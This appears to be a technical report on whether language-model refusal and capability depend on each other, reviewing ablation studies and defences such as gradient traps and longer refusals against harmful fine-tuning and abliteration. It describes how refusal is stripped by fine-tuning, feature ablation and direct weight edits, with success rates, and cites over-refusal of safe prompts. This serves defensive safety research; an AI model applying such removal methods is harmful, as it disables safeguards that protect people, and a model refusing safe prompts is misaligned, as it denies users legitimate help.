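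Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, published in 1930, show how a measurement can produce an apparent asymmetry. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously impaired a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but the rat could still run a simpler maze after losing up to 50%. A 30% lesion would therefore impair performance on the complex maze and spare it on the simpler one, even if both abilities depended on the whole cortex.

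Teuber's remedy was to find a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who shows the reverse pattern. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), gives an example from reading. One patient read all regular words and made-up words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Another read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones.

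Tim Shallice pointed out in 1988 that even a double dissociation can come from a single resource. If performance on two tasks falls along curves of different shapes as the resource is damaged, the curves may cross. A mildly damaged patient then does better on the first task than on the second, and a severely damaged patient does the opposite, but the mildly damaged patient still outperforms the severely damaged one on both tasks. A single resource can't explain the results if each patient outperforms the other on one task, provided that more damage never improves performance.

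This comparison can also separate one-way dependence from unequal sensitivity. In the earlier gate model, cutting the gate leaves refusal at 0 and the other tasks at 0.90. Halving recognition instead leaves refusal at about 0.48 and the other tasks at 0.65. Cutting the gate lowers refusal more, while halving recognition lowers the other tasks more, so a single shared resource cannot explain both results.

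One-way dependence doesn't produce Teuber's full double dissociation, because removing recognition also removes refusal. A removal that destroyed recognition but left refusal intact would be evidence against the dependence.

### Networks without separate modules

Researchers usually inferred from a double dissociation that the two tasks have separate modules. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged this inference with a network that reads words aloud via their meanings and has no separable components. Damage to the network could impair its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, or the reverse, as brain damage had done in two patients.

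In the network Bullinaria describes, damaging the direct connections from spelling to an intermediate layer mainly impaired abstract words, while damaging the connections to "clean-up" units, which correct errors in a word's meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. Abstract words had fewer features of meaning in this network, so they relied less on the clean-up units and more on the direct connections.

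Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections aren't modules in the usual sense, but they contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and damage reveals that difference. This may be enough for a safety claim, because we can ask whether removing refusal impairs a capability without knowing whether either of them is a module.

He also warns that in small networks a single unit can act as a module. In his simulations of a network with 30 intermediate units, many single contributions to an output were larger than the total they fed into, so removing one could change the answer drastically. With 100 units, very few were that large. Earlier work by Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that apparent double dissociations became single ones as networks grew larger and more distributed.

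Bullinaria later found an exception. He trained a network on regular and irregular items and showed it the irregular ones about 30 times as often. He could then produce a double dissociation by removing units from one copy and connections from another, in carefully chosen amounts. This is another reason to use the same kind of removal when testing both directions.

Malharin and colleagues tested Plaut's result in a simpler network with no intermediate layer. They made 100 copies and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damaging connections from spelling to meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but in some copies it impaired concrete words more. Damaging connections within the meaning layer produced only the second pattern. An experimenter who damaged a single copy could therefore have found the less common pattern and mistaken it for the typical one.

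Davies argues that these networks don't refute the use of double dissociations, because researchers never needed them as logical proof of separate modules. A double dissociation is evidence for whichever theory explains it best, and the networks add new candidate theories. Chater agrees that double dissociation is not a general rule for discovering modules, but points out that even a single dissociation is informative if whole classes of model can't reproduce it. For example, if a capability stayed intact at every dose after refusal had gone, this would rule out any model in which refusal and that capability use all the same parts.

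### Two feature sets in Gemma

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova report a double dissociation between two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT. One kind is refusing harmful requests, and the other is refusing questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. They ablated two sets of 250 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20, one set at a time, and counted refusals with a stock-phrase classifier:

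| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Set associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Set associated with questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features changed nothing, and Gemma answered ordinary questions throughout. Each of the two ablations reduced a different kind of refusal more than the other ablation did, so unequal sensitivity to the loss of a single resource can't explain the table. The dose-response curves support the same conclusion, because the targeted kind of refusal fell as Khindkar and Povarova removed more features, while the other kind stayed near its starting level.

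But half of the double dissociation nearly disappears under a second measure, in which a language model rated how far each answer complied on a scale from 0 to 5. Removing the first set raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 (95% interval 0.30 to 1.50). Removing the second raised compliance with questions about the model by only 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.55), because most of the lost refusals had become the polite deflections described earlier. Only the first effect is clear on this measure, which leaves a single dissociation that unequal sensitivity could again explain.

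Another experiment in the paper shows that a model's wording can change a lot without its decision changing. Khindkar and Povarova added a direction associated with harmful requests to Gemma's activations on questions about itself. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the questions, but words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions. Part of the rise came from stock refusals, because the word list included phrases like "I cannot provide".

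The study compares two kinds of refusal, so even a perfect double dissociation would not show whether either kind needs a capability.

### Errors and their signs

Other errors bias $A$ in a predictable direction. Errors that raise $A$ make the dependence of refusal on the capability look more one-way than it is, and errors that lower $A$ make it look less so.

| What the experimenter does | Scores it distorts | Effect on $A$ |
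|---|---|---|
| Uses a capability test so easy or so hard that a loss cannot show | $\tilde D(C\mid B)$ too low | Too high |
| Uses requests that the model nearly always or nearly never refuses | $\tilde D(B\mid C)$ too low | Too low |
| Counts a change of wording as a lost refusal | $\tilde D(B\mid C)$ too high, $\tilde D(C\mid B)$ too low | Too high |
| Counts admissions of ignorance as refusals | $\tilde D(B\mid C)$ too low | Too low |
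| Removes refusal fully but the capability only in part | $\tilde D(B\mid C)$ too low | Too low |
| Removes recognition after the layer where refusal uses it | $\tilde D(B\mid C)$ too low | Too low |
| Uses too few test items | Either, in either direction | Unpredictable |

A test on which a model scores near the maximum can hide a large loss of capability. Suppose that removing refusal lowers a model's score on easy four-option questions from 98% to 97%, and its score on hard ones from 70% to 55%. Guessing would score 25%, so the drops are 0.01 and 0.33 as fractions of the original above-chance scores. An experimenter who used only the easy questions would report that the capability doesn't depend on refusal.

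To avoid the same problem with refusal, Reblitz-Richardson tested Llama on 36 pairs of requests at levels of severity where it refused between 40% and 70% of the time, so the rate had room to rise or fall. This isn't always possible. GPT-OSS-20B refused most harmful items either almost always or almost never, and only 5.6% fell in the middle range.

A classifier that detects refusals by looking for stock phrases can distort both scores. If removing a capability makes a model decline more politely, without those phrases, the classifier records a fall in refusal, and refusal appears to depend on the capability. If an attempt to remove refusal changes the wording in the same way, the experimenter may test the capability in a model that still refuses, and so miss any loss of capability that removing the remaining refusals would cause.

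Small tests make it hard to establish that nothing changed. Khindkar and Povarova used at most 20 prompts of each kind to evaluate the ablations. If none of 20 answers changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 14% (a one-sided 95% limit). Small tests can overstate or understate an asymmetry, but an experimenter who tries several layers or directions and reports only the clearest asymmetry will tend to overstate it. Bullinaria notes a similar selection among patients, where those with the clearest dissociations become the best known.

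### Measuring at the wrong layer

Reblitz-Richardson's work on Llama-3.1-8B shows how much the choice of layer can matter. He used interchange patching either to add harmful content to a run or to remove it, and measured how far the refusal readout moved. If $p$ is the effect of adding harmful content and $q$ the effect of removing it, his statistic is

$$Q = \frac{|p| - |q|}{|p| + |q|}$$

He calls it $A$, but this report uses $Q$ to avoid confusion with the difference between directed scores. $Q$ is positive when adding has the larger effect and negative when removing does.

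At layer 16, adding harmful content moved the readout by +0.142 and removing it moved it by −0.014, so $Q = 0.128/0.156 = +0.82$ (95% interval 0.19 to 0.98). Adding harmful content seemed to make Llama start refusing, but removing it hardly seemed to make Llama stop. At layer 12, $Q$ was −0.28 (interval −0.47 to +0.03), so the imbalance had gone and may even have reversed.

Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama's refusal is already determined before layer 16, so removing the harmful content there comes too late. Removing it at layers 8, 12 and 14 did lower the readout. His explanation doesn't account for why adding harmful content still worked at layer 16, so the refusal may not be completely fixed by then. He also acknowledges that layer 12 was one of several suitable choices.

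Both operations change the harmful content of a request, and both readouts measure refusal. The experiments don't remove refusal or test a capability, so the asymmetry between +0.82 and −0.28 doesn't show whether safety behaviour depends on capability or the reverse.

But intervening at the wrong layer can also distort the directed scores. If an experimenter removed harm recognition from Llama at layer 16 and the model still refused, refusal would seem independent of recognition, even if it had already used recognition at layer 12. In Gemma, too, the double dissociation depends on the layer. Removing the features associated with harmful requests at layer 9 had almost no effect on compliance with those requests. At layer 31, it raised compliance with both harmful requests and questions about the model. Khindkar and Povarova sampled only three of the 42 layers, so the best layer for separating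 the two kinds of refusal could be one they didn't test.

### A checklist for reviewers

- Does the claim name the capability, and does the experiment remove the thing whose loss the claim is about?
- Did the experimenter confirm both removals, and compare each with a matched random control?
- Do the results include several doses, continuing past the point where the first function failed?
- Does each removal leave one function in better condition than the other removal does? If one damaged model is better at both, a single shared resource may explain the result.
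- Did both readouts have room to fall, and would a harder or easier test give the same answer?
- Has a person or a second judge checked what the answers disclose, as well as how they are worded?
- How large a loss could the test have missed with this number of items?
- Do nearby layers give the same result, and did the experimenter choose the layer before seeing it?

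## Making a capability fail when refusal is removed

A developer who publishes a model's weights would like the model to become useless to anyone who removes its refusals. Ordinary training doesn't reliably make a model's capability depend on its refusals in this way. The usual threat is harmful fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. According to *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the resulting model stays competent at its tasks, so a company that offers fine-tuning as a service won't notice the loss of safety if it checks only task performance.

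Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023. According to *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), Henderson's team looked for weights from which a model could still learn harmless tasks but would get stuck when learning harmful ones. The model kept its general competence, and stronger attacks still succeeded. Wang and colleagues want harmful fine-tuning to destroy that competence as well, through a mechanism they call a "gradient trap". Their method, SEAM, is unrelated to the test of computer-operating agents of the same name.

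### How the gradient trap works

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a change to the weights increases the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The trap involves two gradients. One, $g_a$, belongs to the loss on harmful answers, which an attacker wants to lower. The other, $g_b$, belongs to the loss on ordinary answers. If the attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$, the loss on ordinary answers changes by about

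$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

Suppose the two gradients have lengths 2 and 1, and $\eta = 0.1$. If their cosine is 0.5, the attacker's step lowers the ordinary loss by 0.1, so the model gets slightly better at ordinary tasks while learning to comply with harmful requests. If the cosine is −0.5, the same step raises the ordinary loss by 0.1. The developer tries to make the cosine negative before releasing the model.

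To do this, Wang and colleagues train the model on a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta L_{\text{sd}}$$

The self-destructive loss, $L_{\text{sd}}$, is the cosine between the two gradients, so lowering it pushes them toward opposite directions. The unlearning loss, $L_{\text{ul}}$, makes the model worse at producing harmful answers. An attacker then needs more steps to restore that ability, and each step does more damage. The third loss, $L_{\text{up}}$, trains the model to refuse the same harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the defence reduced the model's general performance almost to the level of guessing before any attack.

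Calculating exactly how to lower the cosine between the gradients would require second derivatives for billions of weights. Wang and colleagues instead compute each gradient at the current weights and at slightly shifted weights, and use the difference to approximate the calculation. They prove a bound on the error that shrinks as the shift gets smaller, but too small a shift makes the calculation numerically unstable.

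The formula for $\Delta L_b$ describes only a small first step. It doesn't guarantee that the gradients will still oppose each other after hundreds of steps, so experiments are needed to find out whether the model collapses.

### Before and after harmful fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues attacked the chat version of Llama-2-7B at five strengths, four of which appear below. A classifier scored harmfulness, and competence is the average score on four tests of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning. Both measures are percentages.

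| Strength of attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Competence, undefended | Harmfulness, with trap | Competence, with trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| Weakest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Second weakest | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Second strongest | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| Strongest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Assuming that guessing scores about 25% on these tests, the strongest attack caused a normalised drop in competence of $(50.8 - 26.6)/(50.8 - 25) = 0.94$ in the defended model. Subtracting the drop of 0.05 that the same attack caused in the undefended control model gives a corrected score of 0.89.

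The opposing gradients seem to cause the collapse. Without $L_{\text{sd}}$, attacks left competence largely unaffected. When Wang and colleagues reduced the weight $\beta$ of $L_{\text{sd}}$ to a hundredth of its usual value, the second-strongest attack produced a model quite usable to an attacker, with a harmfulness of 67.5 and a competence of 47.3.

Under the second-weakest attack, the defended model lost almost a third of its above-chance competence but still refused in the sample answers. In another test, a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was ordinary. Harmfulness rose to 76.6 in the undefended model but only to 9.5 in the defended one, whose competence stayed at 50.8. The defence therefore works partly by making the safety behaviour harder to remove. The capability depends on that behaviour only where a stronger attack lowers competence.

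### Hazardous knowledge or fluency

After a strong attack, the model writes strings of common words like "to", "the" and "and" instead of sentences. It has lost its general fluency, so it can't express whatever hazardous knowledge it still has.

The knowledge could survive in the weights, as it often does after unlearning. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed model by training it on 10,000 ordinary examples, harmful examples or a mixture, using 50 times as much computation as the attack. Competence rose from 24.5 to at most 25.8, compared with 51.6 originally. This is good evidence that the damage is hard to undo, though they tried only one training recipe. The experiment doesn't show whether a probe or decoder could still extract hazardous facts.

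Testing the intact defended model for hazardous knowledge would also be useful, because the unlearning loss may have suppressed some of that knowledge before any attack. Such suppression would protect the model in roughly the way data filtering does, without making the knowledge depend on refusal.

The score of 0.89 is a value of $\tilde D(C\mid B)$ for general competence, measured for one way of removing refusal. The score in the other direction depends on how the experimenter measures safety. A model that produces only gibberish can't write a refusal, so destroying its fluency would give $D(B\mid C) = 1$ if safety is measured by refusal rate. If safety is measured by the absence of harmful answers, the same model counts as perfectly safe and the drop is zero. Using refusal rate therefore makes the dependence mutual and $A$ close to zero, even though the defence may be working as its designers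 intended. If the capability removed is only hazardous knowledge, $D(B\mid C)$ could be much lower, because a fluent model may be able to refuse without knowing the relevant facts.

### Two other routes to collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, specify what the collapsed model should do, which is to repeat one fixed word whatever the context. At each step of safety training, they calculate where one step of harmful fine-tuning would take the weights. They then adjust the current weights so that the model would be more likely to collapse at that point:

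$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{collapse}}\bigl(\theta - s\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $s$ is the size of the imagined step, and $w$ sets the importance of the trap. The first term keeps the model helpful and safe in normal use.

After Gemma-2-9B was fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples, a moderation model judged 11.3% of its answers harmful with the trap, compared with 65.5% with ordinary safety training. The trap hardly affected harmless fine-tuning. Averaged over three models, accuracy with the trap was 93.7% on sentiment (93.0% without it), 84.9% on news topics (85.6% without it) and 40.7% on mathematics (the same without it), though Qwen2-7B lost three points in mathematics.

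The main results include no competence scores after harmful fine-tuning, so they give no value for $D(C\mid B)$. Yi and colleagues plot the collapse loss and take its sharp rise as a sign that the trap has activated. But they define the loss so that a low value means collapse, which makes the rise hard to interpret. A sample answer that breaks down and repeats the word "error" is more convincing evidence.

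Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, train a model to give well-written but irrelevant answers to harmful requests. A request about cyberbullying might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. They argue that harmful fine-tuning makes these answers less likely and, because the answers are good general text, also damages the model's ability to write good text.

This argument has a gap, because a model can become less likely to describe coffee-making when someone asks about a bomb and still describe it well when someone asks about coffee. The accompanying proof shows only that general performance can fall under some settings of a simplified model.

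The measured loss is nevertheless large. In Llama-2-7B-chat with this defence, harmful fine-tuning lowered the score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, from 47.0% to 29.3%. That removed 80% of the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Harmless fine-tuning raised the score to 49.1%. On OpenBookQA, another four-option test, the model scored 13.8% after harmful fine-tuning. This is worse than guessing, so the model must have lost more than facts. Chen and colleagues don't report these scores for an undefended model after the same harmful fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the loss the defence caused.

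The defence also makes the model give irrelevant answers instead of refusing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a variant that puts a fixed refusal sentence before the irrelevant answer. Wang and colleagues cite *Token Buncher* (2026), which later extended self-destruction to harmful reinforcement learning.

### A price on one route

Wang and colleagues consider a defended model compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its competence exceeds 30%. None of the main attacks on Llama-2 met both conditions, but three of their other results did:

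| Test | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, with trap | Competence, with trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, one attack strength | 77.4 | 17.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one attack strength | 78.0 | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, kinds of harm absent from the trap's training | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |

The trap still reduced harmfulness a lot in these cases, and the classifier can misclassify agreeable wording as real help. But the results don't support the claim that an attacker must always choose between a safe model and a broken one.

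A more serious problem is that someone can remove refusal without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested a direct edit to the weights, and it succeeded 98–99% of the time both with and without the trap. They report no competence scores after the edit, so it is unclear how much competence the model loses. The trap wouldn't be expected to make it lose more, because the trap is trained to oppose the gradients an attacker would follow in fine-tuning, and a direct edit doesn't follow them.

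$c^{*}$ is the least effort needed to end refusal by any method. If a direct edit already takes less effort than fine-tuning, making fine-tuning much harder does not change $c^{*}$. The high value of $\tilde D(C\mid B)$ therefore describes removal by harmful fine-tuning and may not hold for other methods.

Wang and colleagues partly answer the objection about limited adversaries. They tried several attacks designed with the defence in mind, including some meant to preserve competence, and report that the trap still worked. They also tried much longer attacks. Some made the model collapse completely, but one left harmfulness at 9.9 and competence at 39.2, just short of their definition of a compromised model. They leave to future work attacks that pursue a particular harmful task while preserving other capabilities, and tests on much larger models. Longer attacks are a concern for this whole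 family of defences, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training.

### Legitimate users and fresh copies

A trap that destroys models could also hurt people who fine-tune them for good reasons. Wang and colleagues found little sign of this when they fine-tuned Llama-2 on ordinary tasks. Accuracy with the trap was 94.4% on sentiment (94.0% without it), 89.7% on news topics (90.0%) and 17.3% on mathematics (18.8%). When they fine-tuned on harmless requests that sound sensitive, competence stayed at 52.4, and the defended model wrongly refused 8% of safe prompts, compared with 14% for the undefended one. A harder case would be a moderation team that trains a model on harmful exchanges to detect them.

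Installing the trap can make a model less capable even for users who never fine-tune it. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's competence score from 61.5 to 55.2, a loss of about a sixth of its above-chance score. Llama-2 lost less than one point.

Yi and colleagues argue for collapse as a defence because models relearn quickly. They tested two unlearning defences in Llama-2-7B, and after about 400 steps of harmful fine-tuning the defended models had learned the harmful material about as well as an undefended one. They conclude that a defence has to remove the general ability to learn, because a capable model can relearn whatever a developer selectively erased.

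However, collapse ruins only one copy of the model. The failed repairs show that a ruined copy is hard to restore, but if the weights are published, an attacker can download them again and try a gentler attack, or start from a different model that has no trap. The defence is better suited to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, which is the setting Yi and colleagues consider. The company keeps the weights, so it can limit the number of attempts and investigate a model whose output suddenly becomes incoherent.

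### Training longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, try to protect refusal by changing how a model expresses it. They suspect that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the signal in one direction, which makes it easy to remove. They trained three models on 4,289 harmful requests with longer answers, each consisting of a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. Another 5,711 ordinary examples helped to preserve general competence. They then tried to remove refusal by removing a single direction:

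| Model | Style of refusal | Refusal before | Refusal after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Usual | 100.0% | 20.7% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Extended | 100.0% | 92.7% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Usual | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Extended | 100.0% | 90.9% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Usual | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
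| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Extended | 100.0% | 96.7% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Models that give longer refusals clearly resist this kind of removal better, but they score about one point lower on MMLU before it is attempted. However, the judge sorted answers only into safe and unsafe, so it might have counted a model as refusing when the model had lost the explicit refusal but still wrote the neutral overview.

It is less clear that capability now depends on refusal. The normalised drop in MMLU rose from 0.03 to 0.21 in Llama-2 and from 0.04 to 0.15 in the smaller Qwen model, but fell slightly in the larger Qwen model. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested many candidate directions and found that those that reduced refusal more also tended to reduce competence more. They attribute this to refusal becoming more intertwined with general functioning. But refusal stayed above 90% in all the extended models in the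 table, so these drops don't show how much capability the models would lose if refusal were removed completely.

Spreading refusal over more directions can make it harder to find and remove. But as in the gate model, removing it reduces the model's competence only if some of those directions also serve other tasks.

The best evidence for judging the defence would come from removing refusal completely from the usual and extended versions of a model, by several methods, and comparing the smallest loss of competence that any method causes in each version. Wang and colleagues provide part of this evidence. When they added training on 500 longer, more varied refusals to the gradient trap, the success rate of the direct edit fell to 36%, but they don't report how the successful edits affected competence.

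### Widening what refusal uses

Reblitz-Richardson proposes making refusal use more of what a model understands. He suggests training the attention heads that write OLMo 3's refusal signal to use the moral directions that the model's moral judgement already uses. Exchanging more moral content would then change refusal as much as it changes judgement.

He sees a possible starting point in one of his results. When he swapped the moral content, except the harm direction, between paired requests, the refusal readout still moved by −0.0133 (95% interval −0.023 to −0.005). This suggests that refusal already uses a little moral content other than harm. However, the effect is smaller than 0.0238, the smallest his experiment could reliably detect.

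If the training worked, $D(B\mid C)$ would rise, but $D(C\mid B)$ might not. We also don't know how much the training would harm the rest of the model. Llama-3.1-8B lost some moral judgement along with its refusal, which is somewhat encouraging, but it differs from OLMo in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wants comparisons that change one thing at a time, such as two differently trained versions of the same base model.

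The experiment would compare two versions of a model, one whose refusal uses mainly the harm direction and one whose refusal uses broad moral content. An interchange sweep would confirm the difference. The experimenter would then remove refusal from both versions by several methods, including further training, and test hazardous knowledge and general competence before and after. Brief retraining on ordinary text would show whether any lost capability was easy to restore. If the broader version lost more capability under even the least damaging method, and the loss persisted after retraining, broadening the basis for refusal would have made removing it more damaging to capability. If the broader version only refused more disguised requests, and lost no more capability than the other version once refusal was removed, broadening would have helped the model recognise such requests without making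 refusal harder to remove.
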